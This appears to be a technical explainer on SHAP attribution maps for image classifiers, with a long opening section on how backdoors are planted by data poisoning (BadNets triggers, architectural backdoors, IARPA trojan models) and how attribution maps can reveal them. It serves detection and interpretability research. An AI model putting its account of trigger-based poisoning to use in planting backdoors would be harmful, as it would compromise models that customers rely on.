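# SHAP attribution maps for image classifiers and their use in finding backdoors

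## Image classifiers, backdoors and Shapley values

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of one input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and the result is usually shown as an attribution map, a picture with red where the image raised the score of a chosen class and blue where it lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Some classifiers contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when the image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Security researchers are interested in attribution maps because a map with its red on the trigger would reveal the backdoor.

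### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one number per class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, dog and frog among them, so a classifier for it returns ten numbers. The raw numbers are logits. A logit can be negative, has no upper limit, and matters only in comparison with the others. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_m$ into probabilities that add up to one:

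$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. If dog and frog were the only classes, a dog logit of 6 and a frog logit of 2 would give probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. Adding 10 to both logits would change neither probability.

A SHAP explanation always concerns one output of the model, such as the logit or probability for a single class. It can cover what raised or lowered the frog logit even for an image that the model labels "dog". The map can depend on whether the logit or the probability is explained, and also on the choice of baseline, the image or images that supply replacement values for "missing" pixels.

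### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first backdoor attack on image classifiers. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and then checks its accuracy on held-out images. The attacker wants a network that passes this check but misclassifies images with the trigger.

The customer specifies the architecture, so an attacker can't add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the classifier. A single ordinary network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training data. They picked a fraction of the training images at random, stamped the trigger on copies of them, gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted, added them to the training set and trained as usual. The network learns to associate the trigger with the label in the same way that it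 learns to classify ordinary images.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the stamping step as

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ holds the trigger's pixels, and the mask $M$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image $x'$ is therefore identical to the clean one outside the trigger. The class that the attacker wants for triggered images is the target class, $y_t$. The attack success rate is the share of $N$ triggered images that the backdoored model $F$ assigns to it:

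$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[F(x'_k)=y_t\right]$$

Gu and colleagues began with networks that classify handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image of the set. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of misclassifying one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested only on clean images could not detect the attack. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

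Street signs were harder, because signs appear at many sizes and angles. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

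They also looked inside the networks. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) responded specifically to the trigger. The street-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor can therefore have an identifiable mechanism inside the network. An attribution map assigns credit to input pixels, so it does not show that mechanism.

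Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, though they can also edit the trained weights directly. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in the architecture itself, where it survived complete retraining. They compared it with a poisoned network on CIFAR-10, using a 3-by-3 black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom left corner as the trigger. The poisoned network, the best of 50 they trained, classified 81.2% of clean images and 10.1% of triggered ones correctly. A ten-class model scores about 10% if it guesses at random or gives every image the same label. The checkerboard also lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor, from 81.4% to 77.8%.

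Triggers have since become more varied. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls "trojans". Many of the image models had patch triggers, which, like the checkerboard, cover a small area of the image. Others had whole-image triggers, such as a sepia filter. Some triggers worked only on images of one class, only in one part of the image or only in one colour.

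Reese and colleagues also point out a weakness in the definition. A network that keeps misclassifying some kind of image may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Almost any network also has adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to make it fail, and from the outside these can look much like triggers. A backdoor differs from both in that somebody put it there, which is hard to establish by examining the finished model.

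### Why a planted cause makes a good test

For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows the correct attribution map. If a map for a photograph of a harvester marks the hay, the method may have failed, or the network may recognise harvesters by their hay. Researchers usually test a map by deleting the marked pixels and checking whether the output drops. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that an image with pixels deleted no longer resembles the training images, so the output may change for that reason alone.

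Planting a trigger in a network gives researchers a known cause to check an attribution map against. Lin and colleagues trained a network to label any picture containing a yellow square as a "tench", a kind of fish. The attribution map they show for a clean photograph of a harvester marks the harvester. When the square was added to the corner of the same photograph, the network labeled it "tench", but the map marked the hay. This is an error in the map rather than a quirk of the network, because the experimenters know that the square changed the label. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea with 12 planted trojans of three types, and tested whether interpretability tools could help people discover them.

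This ground truth is imperfect. Yang and colleagues point out that the test of Lin and colleagues does not guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the changed prediction. If a network classifies an image correctly without the trigger and gives the target class with it, the trigger made the difference on that image, but the rest of the image may also have played a part. With triggers that work only on a single class, the object in the picture is also part of the cause, so a map that marked only the trigger would be incomplete.

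### The Shapley value

Shapley's problem was how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they earn together. Such a game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$, which is the amount its members can earn by themselves. The empty coalition earns nothing, so $v(\emptyset)=0$, and the total to be divided is $v(N)$.

Narahari's lecture notes *The Shapley Value* (2012) give an example with three players. A coalition earns 300 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and nothing otherwise. The players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the total. Player 1 receives 300 in the four of six orders where he does not arrive first, so he averages 200. Player 2 receives 300 only in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2, so each averages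 50. The three averages add up to 300.

That average is the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the value $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders, and all $n$ players in $n!$ orders.

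The case for this rule over any other rests on four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Null player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Linearity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the shares in each, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$, and multiplying a game by a number multiplies the shares by it.

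Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all these axioms. In a "unanimity" game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some group $R$ and 0 otherwise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the axioms fully determine each player's share in such a game. Players outside $R$ get nothing (null player), players inside get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares sum to 1 (efficiency), so each member of $R$ gets $1/|R|$. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with only one possible set of weights, so by linearity the axioms determine the shares in every game.

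Of the four axioms, linearity looks least like a fairness requirement. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, showed that one can drop it. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity: if a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's share in the first game must be at least as large as in the second. Only the Shapley value meets these three conditions. Lundberg and Lee used this version for models.

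### From a game to a prediction

Lundberg and Lee were not the first to apply Shapley values to models; *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) lists earlier work from 2007, 2010 and 2014. The translation goes as follows. The players are the pixels of the image $x$, or regions of it. A coalition $S$ is the set of pixels that keep their values from $x$, while all others take theirs from a baseline $b$. The worth of the coalition is the change in the chosen output $f$, say the frog logit, relative to the baseline:

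$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{N\setminus S})-f(b)$$

The replacement is necessary because most networks cannot process an image with missing regions. Lundberg and Lee use a more general definition: the average output over possible values of the missing features, given the ones that are present. A fixed baseline, or an average over several, is a practical approximation to this.

What they added to the earlier work was a view of the explanation as a small model in its own right. Give each player a switch $z_i$, 1 for present and 0 for missing. An additive explanation is a function

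$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

in which $\phi_0$ is the output for the baseline and each feature adds its own fixed amount, whatever the other switches are doing. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods have this form, and then asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires $g$ to equal the model's real output when every switch is on, so that the contributions sum to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. (This property also goes by additivity or completeness, and it is the efficiency axiom in another guise.) Missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency is Young's monotonicity: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three.

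The uniqueness theorem holds only for a given way of representing missing features, so two people using different baselines can get different attributions that are each correct for their baseline. It also applies only to exact Shapley values. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore $2^{1024}$ coalitions, roughly $10^{308}$, which is too many to evaluate. Any SHAP map of single pixels is therefore an estimate whose accuracy depends on the algorithm.

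### Dog, trigger and background

With three players one can do the whole calculation by hand. Bober-Irizar and colleagues published SHAP maps of a dog photograph with and without their checkerboard, for the dog class and for the frog class, where their backdoored models put the triggered image. The example here has the same set-up with invented numbers. The players are the dog $D$, the trigger $T$ and the background $B$, and the output is the frog logit, measured from its level for the baseline:

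$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(D)=-2,\quad v(T)=8,\quad v(D,T)=8$$

The background adds nothing to any coalition, so, for example, $v(B)=0$ and $v(D,B)=-2$. The dog alone lowers the frog logit by 2, as expected. The trigger alone raises it by 8, and adding the dog when the trigger is already present doesn't change it. In each joining order, a player's contribution is the change in $v$ when it joins.

| Joining order | Dog adds | Trigger adds | Background adds |
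|---|---|---|---|
| D, T, B | −2 | +10 | 0 |
| D, B, T | −2 | +10 | 0 |
| B, D, T | −2 | +10 | 0 |
| T, D, B | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| T, B, D | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| B, T, D | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | +9 | 0 |

The SHAP values are +9 for the trigger, −1 for the dog and 0 for the background. They sum to 8, which is $v(D,T,B)$. If the baseline's frog logit were 0.5, the frog logit for the triggered image would be 8.5.

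The method in the sketch of the uniqueness proof gives the same answer faster. The game is −2 times the unanimity game of the dog, plus 8 times that of the trigger, plus 2 times that of the pair, because $8-(-2)-8=2$. The trigger gets $8+\tfrac{2}{2}=9$ and the dog gets $-2+\tfrac{2}{2}=-1$. The pair's 2 arises because the trigger cancels the dog's effect when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

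Adding the trigger to the baseline raises the frog logit by 8, and removing it from the full image lowers the logit by 10. The trigger's SHAP value of 9 is an average over such changes, not the result of any single experiment. Replacing the dog with baseline pixels in the triggered image leaves the frog logit unchanged. The dog's SHAP value of −1 comes entirely from coalitions without the trigger, so blue on the dog does not mean that the dog is lowering the frog logit in this image. The additive explanation is exact for the full image and the baseline, but local accuracy does not guarantee that it matches the model for the combinations in between. It gives −1 for the dog alone, where the model gives −2, and 9 for the trigger alone, where the model gives 8.

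If the trigger works only on dogs, like the class-specific triggers that Reese and colleagues describe, then $v(T)=0$ and the other values stay the same. When the dog is added first, it contributes −2 and the trigger contributes 10. When the trigger is added first, it contributes 0 and the dog contributes 8. Averaging over the two orders gives +5 for the trigger and +3 for the dog. The dog is now red on a map for "frog", which is correct because this backdoor does nothing without a dog in the picture.

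## How SHAP values are computed for the pixels of an image

The dog example had only eight coalitions. With sixteen regions there are 65,536, which is still feasible for a small classifier, but with a hundred there are about $10^{30}$. Nearly all the computation goes into running the network, which has to classify a separate composite image for each coalition.

Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and the partition explainer estimate Shapley values by running the network on a selection of coalitions. They need only the network's outputs, so they work even on a model behind a web interface. DeepSHAP and expected gradients instead use derivatives, or quantities close to them, from inside the network. They usually take far less computation, but they need the network's weights and do not, in general, compute the Shapley value.

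Most of the formulas below assume a single baseline $b$. With several baselines, the attributions are averages over them, and the sampling methods run the network once per coalition for each baseline.

### Permutation sampling

This method averages over a random sample of the joining orders instead of all of them. For each order, start from the baseline image, copy in the pixels of the explained image one at a time, and run the network after each copy to see what the new pixel adds. With $m$ orders, the estimate is

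$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[v(S_{k,i}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{k,i})\bigr]$$

Here $S_{k,i}$ is the set of pixels that come before pixel $i$ in the $k$-th order. One order requires $n$ runs of the network, plus a single run for the baseline. The estimate has no systematic error, and its random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

That can still be slow for a small trigger. Suppose a backdoor works only when all nine pixels of a 3-by-3 checkerboard are present, and that it then raises the frog logit by 9. By symmetry, each pixel in the trigger has a Shapley value of 1. But in any single order, the last of them to be added gets the whole 9. After ten orders of a 32-by-32 image, which take about 10,000 runs, a given trigger pixel still has a 31% chance of an estimate of exactly zero. Reducing the typical error for one trigger pixel to 10% takes about 800 orders, or more than 800,000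 runs.

The contributions still sum to the right total even after one order, because the changes along any order add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the baseline. Checking additivity therefore can't reveal this kind of error.

The permutation explainer in the SHAP software runs through each order forwards and then backwards. In the dog example, the trigger adds 10 in one direction and 8 in the other, so averaging one pair of runs gives exactly 9. One pair gives exact values whenever players interact only in pairs, but the nine-pixel trigger still needs many orders. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52 corrected how one of this explainer's functions calculates its evaluation budget, so the same call may use a different number of runs in older versions.

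### KernelSHAP on superpixels

The usual remedy is to reduce the number of players by grouping pixels into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar-looking pixels that are switched on and off together. LIME, an older explanation method, also used superpixels, and replaced each "missing" one with an average of the pixels around it. If the whole checkerboard lies inside one superpixel, credit no longer has to be divided by chance among its nine pixels.

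KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values of all regions together. It draws coalitions, runs the network on each and fits an additive explanation to the results by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weighting function $\pi$ is the "kernel" in Kernel SHAP. Its weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the contributions to sum to $v(N)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all $2^n$ coalitions, the best fit gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's weights are chosen by judgement and generally don't give Shapley values.

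The dog example shows why a regression can compute SHAP values. With three players, all six coalitions between empty and full have the same weight, 1/3. The trigger alone is worth 8, which fits best if $\phi_T=8$. The dog and background together are worth −2, and since the three shares must total 8, that coalition fits best if $\phi_T=10$. With the total fixed, the error for each of the other four coalitions depends only on the dog's share or only on the background's. Least squares therefore gives the trigger the mean of 8 and 10, which is 9. The same reasoning gives −1 for the dog and 0 for the background.

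The weights become very unequal as the number of regions grows. With 15 regions, a coalition of one region has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Few coalitions have only one region present or only one missing, and each of these isolates the effect of that region.

Using every coalition takes on the order of $2^n+n^3$ operations, where the second term is for solving the regression. In practice, the user limits the number of samples. TrustyAI, an explanation library with its own SHAP explainer, defaults to 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or 2,148 for 50 superpixels. With ten baselines, the network would run 21,480 times. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples without superpixels for images of handwritten digits.

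"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also measured KernelSHAP's efficiency by repeating estimates 200 times at each sample size. For the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling, especially with a penalty that pushes small contributions towards zero. But the models were two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of 100, so this is only weak evidence about image networks.

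The map also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels. For example, eight of the checkerboard's nine pixels may fall in one superpixel and the ninth in its neighbour. If the backdoor needs all nine, the two superpixels are equally necessary and get equal shares of the attribution. Half the attribution then goes to a region that contains only one trigger pixel. An easy way to check for this is to redraw the superpixels with other settings and compare the resulting maps.

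### The partition explainer

The SHAP software's partition explainer doesn't need fixed regions. It cuts the image in half, cuts each half in half and so on down to single pixels, and then shares out the credit from the top of this tree. At the first cut the two halves $A$ and $B$ are the only players, so $A$ receives the ordinary two-player Shapley value:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(A\cup B)-v(B)\bigr]$$

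The explainer then divides $A$'s share between $A$'s two halves by the same rule, once with $B$ absent and once with $B$ present, and averages the results.

Splitting an image of $n$ pixels down to single pixels takes about $2n^2/3$ runs of the classifier, or roughly 700,000 for 1,024 pixels. Users normally set a much lower limit. The explainer splits the rectangles with the largest effects first, and when it reaches the limit, it divides each unsplit rectangle's share evenly among its pixels. A strong patch trigger therefore tends to appear in fine detail against a blocky background, and a uniform block of colour may mean only that the explainer stopped splitting there. The explainer can also miss a trigger whose effect cancels against something else in the same rectangle, because the rectangle as a whole then seems unimportant.

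The tree also changes the values assigned to pixels. Suppose it splits a row of four pixels into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a backdoor adds 1 to the output when pixels 1, 2 and 3 are all present. The Shapley value gives those three pixels 1/3 each. With the tree, each half receives 1/2 because both are needed. Pixels 1 and 2 split theirs equally, getting 1/4 each, while pixel 3 gets the full 1/2 because pixel 4 has no effect. The three pixels are interchangeable in their effect on the output, but they get unequal shares solely because of where the tree splits the row.

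The result is an Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who form groups. SHAP version 0.48, released in June 2025, added Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups within groups, and a separate explainer for user-defined coalitions.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values (2019)* argues that methods that treat the model as a black box depend on sampling, which makes them noisy or slow. The obvious alternative is to use gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every pixel, whereas a single sampled order of 1,024 pixels takes hundreds of times more computation.

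The trouble is that a gradient describes tiny changes, whereas replacing a pixel with its baseline value is a large one. Consider a function of two pixels with a cap,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

at the image (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The sum is 2, well past the cap, so a small change in either pixel does nothing and both gradients are zero. This is saturation. The pixels clearly matter, since without them the output would be 0. Either pixel alone raises the output to 1 and the other then adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. A backdoor can have the same shape. If half a checkerboard is enough to produce "frog", the gradient on a complete checkerboard may be close to zero.

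Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the image. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, use the method to catch triggered images at the moment a network classifies them, and define it as

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$ the image is the baseline, at $\alpha=1$ it is the image being explained, and in between it is a blend of the two. In the capped example the blend is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The two pixels sum to the cap at $\alpha=1/2$, so the gradient with respect to each pixel is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each pixel gets 1/2, the same as its Shapley value.

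The contributions always sum to $f(x)-f(b)$, because the integral adds up every change in the output as the input moves from $b$ to $x$. For a real network, the software approximates the integral with a sum over, say, 50 evenly spaced blends, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass.

### Where path integrals and Shapley values part

The two methods agree on the capped sum partly because it treats both pixels alike. With the same image and baseline, take instead

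$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$$

Neither pixel has any effect alone, and together they produce an output of 1, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. Along the path, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha^2$, which integrates to 1/3, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha^2$, which integrates to 2/3.

The Shapley calculation evaluates the function only where each pixel is fully present or fully absent, and at those four points $x_1x_2^2$ equals $x_1x_2$. Integrated gradients use only the blends between baseline and image, where the exponent does matter. In effect, they split the credit equally among the three factors of $x_1\cdot x_2\cdot x_2$, two of which belong to $x_2$. Neither method is mistaken, but they measure different things, and in an actual triggered image the checkerboard is fully present rather than blended in at 40% strength.

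Integrated gradients can give no credit to a pixel that has a large Shapley value. For example, a detector that responds only when two pixels are both bright could compute $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For the image (1, 0.9) and a black baseline, the output is 0.9, and each pixel has a Shapley value of 0.45 because the output is 0 if either pixel is black. Integrated gradients give the second pixel the full 0.9 and the first pixel nothing, because the second pixel is slightly darker all along the path from the baseline to the image and so it alone determines the minimum. For the image (0.9, 1), the first pixel would get all the credit. A gradient-based map of a trigger can therefore leave out pixels that the backdoor needs.

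### Expected gradients and sampling error

The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, and expected gradients deal with this by averaging over many. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method uses training images as references. SHAP's version is GradientExplainer, and the name GradientSHAP is also common. For each of $s$ samples, the software draws a random baseline $b^{(k)}$ and a random position $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1, and takes one gradient:

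$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\bigl(x_i-b^{(k)}_i\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(b^{(k)}+\alpha_k\bigl(x-b^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Each sample takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels. Because a single sample covers only one point on one path, steep functions cause large errors. For example, if a trigger has strength $t$, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the network responds with $f(t)=t^{10}$, the trigger is the only player and its correct contribution is 1.

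Since $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, about 65% of the rise happens in the last tenth of the path. The chance that 20 random positions all miss that tenth is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. When they do, the estimate averages 0.39 instead of 1. In other runs, several samples land near the end and the estimate is too high. The standard error is 0.46 with 20 samples and about 0.05 with 2,000.

With only one baseline, evenly spaced positions avoid this problem. Twenty of them, each in the middle of its interval, give 0.99. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP don't have the problem here because they compare $f(1)$ with $f(0)$ and never evaluate $f$ in the steep part. They have difficulty with triggers made of many separate players, as in the nine-pixel example.

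### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids both the path and most of the sampling. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares what happens inside the network for the image with what happens for the baseline. For a unit with a single input $u$ and output $h(u)$, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with a multiplier, the ratio of the two differences:

$$m=\frac{h(u_x)-h(u_b)}{u_x-u_b}$$

where $u_x$ is the input the unit receives for the image and $u_b$ the one it receives for the baseline. In the capped sum the cap's input rises from 0 to 2 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2, where the gradient was zero. The backward pass then chains multipliers together as it would derivatives, multiplying along each route through the network and summing over routes. The contribution of a pixel is its combined multiplier times $(x_i-b_i)$. In the example that is 1/2 for each pixel.

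DeepSHAP repeats this for every baseline and averages the results. Each baseline takes one forward and one backward pass over the image and baseline together. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gives a theoretical justification for using a background distribution of baselines, and extends the method to chains of different types of model. According to the SHAP documentation, the error in the average output over the baselines falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ background images. The documentation rates 100 images as good and 1,000 as very good, and warns that using the whole training set would take an unreasonable amount of computation.

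Lundberg and Lee proposed using exact Shapley values for each simple component and combining them with the chain rule. The result is only approximate, because this method treats the network as if it were linear between components. For $\min(2x_1+x_2,\,2)$, again going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the multiplier of the cap is 2/3, so the method assigns 4/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. Their exact Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2.

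Even for a single component of a network, the computed attributions aren't always Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and were paid \$5 in total, based on the best score. The Shapley shares are \$3, \$2 and \$0, and people's answers agreed much better with these than with the shares from competing methods. Max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several values, also requires dividing credit for a maximum. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch models, assigns the whole change in output from the baseline to the largest input. For inputs of 5, 4 and 0 and a baseline of zeros, the attributions would be 5, 0 and 0.

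The map can also depend on how the model's code is written, so two models with identical outputs for every image can get different maps. If the code uses PyTorch's minimum function, Captum's rule for two varying inputs splits the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 0.9) equally, giving 0.45 to each input. If the code computes the same value as $x_1-\max(x_1-x_2,0)$, the form a network of ordinary ReLU units would learn, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.9.

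### What the additivity check catches

All these methods should satisfy additivity, meaning that the SHAP values sum to the model's output for the image minus its average output for the baselines. Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and the partition explainer satisfy it by construction, so checking the sum catches little besides bugs. With expected gradients, a mismatch indicates too few samples. The check is most useful for DeepSHAP, which needs a special rule for every non-linear operation and treats any operation without one as linear.

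*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of the genomics library tangermeme, gives an example using a model that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. One custom non-linear layer in the model had no rule, and the attribution sums for 20 baselines were off by between 0.66 and 1.40. Adding the rule reduced the errors to less than one millionth.

The faulty map looked fine because it highlighted the correct stretch of DNA, though too strongly. It also highlighted a weaker version of that stretch, which did not show up at all in the corrected map. In an image, this kind of error could produce a convincing red patch where there should be little or no red.

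SHAP checks additivity by default, and has done so for PyTorch models since version 0.43 (October 2023), according to SHAP's *Releases*. Turning the check off removes the error message but does not correct the map. Captum runs the check only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. It then returns one discrepancy for each pair of image and baseline, which is stricter than checking only the average, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

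Small discrepancies are normal. As a rule of thumb, tangermeme says that a missing rule routinely causes errors above 0.01, while rounding errors are usually 0.001 or less. Rounding errors were much larger on a GPU than on a CPU, so a doubtful case is worth repeating on a CPU or with double-precision numbers. Captum's error figure is also meaningless if the user has supplied a custom function for the final attributions. In the genomics example, this produced apparent errors of 2 to 4 for a correct map.

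Shares can pass the check and still be incorrect, because any split of the same total passes it. For $x_1x_2^2$, the shares (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3) both sum to 1.

### Transformers

DeepLIFT's rules were designed for convolutional networks, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. According to *XAI for Transformers (2022)*, gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable mainly because of attention heads and LayerNorm, a layer that rescales values.

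Multiplying gradients by the changes in the inputs gives the wrong total for both attention and LayerNorm. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. When two factors both go from 0 to 1, their product rises by 1, but multiplying each factor's gradient by its change gives 1 for each, or 2 in total. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves its output almost unchanged. With a baseline of zeros, the gradients times the changes therefore sum to about zero, however much the output has changed.

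As of June 2026, Captum's DeepLIFT code partly fixes this. It used to apply its rules only to layers that were separate PyTorch modules. It now also intercepts many operations inside the model's code, including matrix multiplication, softmax, the GELU activation, reciprocal square roots and products of two varying quantities. In the product above, Captum now gives each factor an attribution of 1/2.

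But Captum still has no rule for PyTorch's built-in LayerNorm or fused attention function, which performs the whole attention step in one call, so it uses the ordinary gradient for both. The new rules apply to these operations only when a transformer's code writes out their steps individually, so the additivity check is essential for any DeepSHAP map of a transformer.

SHAP has changed less. Its listed PyTorch additions from version 0.44 to 0.52 are one activation function and two layers that only pass data along or reshape it. The notes for the 0.53 release candidate list no rule for attention or LayerNorm either, and PyTorch support is still described as preliminary in the package description.

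Even a map that passes the check may contain artefacts of the model's architecture. *DAVE (2026)* proposes a way to separate these artefacts from the stable parts of an attribution in vision transformers, and reports sharper and more stable maps than those from existing methods.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* raises a more basic objection. It proves that transformers cannot represent the linear or additive models on which attribution methods rely. A transformer still has Shapley values, because they exist for any game, but an additive summary will misstate the model's output for some coalitions between the empty one and the full one, as it did for the dog alone.

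The sampling methods don't need the missing rules because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. The patches are also a natural choice of players. *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for the Shapley library shapiq, treats each patch as a player and computes its contribution to the predicted class.

### Choosing an estimator

For one suspicious image, it is usually practical to use a few dozen regions and a sampling method, which estimates actual Shapley values. Derivative-based methods make more sense for screening thousands of images, but they need a separate backward pass for each class. Sampling methods can produce maps for all classes from the same runs, because each run of the network returns every class's score.

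In the table, $n$ is the number of pixels or regions, and the counts for methods that need only outputs are for one baseline.

| Estimator | Cost | Access | What a failed additivity check suggests | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ runs | Outputs | A bug | Up to about 16 regions |
| Permutation sampling | $n$ runs per order | Outputs | A bug | Dozens to hundreds of regions, or to check a faster method |
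| KernelSHAP | One run per sampled coalition, often a few thousand | Outputs | A bug | Dozens of superpixels |
| Partition explainer | A budget set by the user, up to about $2n^2/3$ runs | Outputs | A bug | When the size and place of the important area are unknown |
| DeepSHAP | One forward and backward pass per baseline, over image and baseline together | Weights, and a rule for every non-linear operation | An operation without a rule | Many images, on a convolutional network |
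| Integrated gradients | One forward and backward pass per step | Gradients | Too few steps | A single, well-chosen baseline |
| Expected gradients | One forward and backward pass per sample | Gradients | Too few samples | Many baselines, on a network that DeepSHAP does not support |

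## Choosing the baseline and the output to explain

Every SHAP value is a comparison with the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a map of the frog logit for a photograph explains why that logit differs from its value for the black image. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline changes the difference being explained, even though the network and the photograph stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* frames the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" and concludes that every attribution method makes such assumptions.

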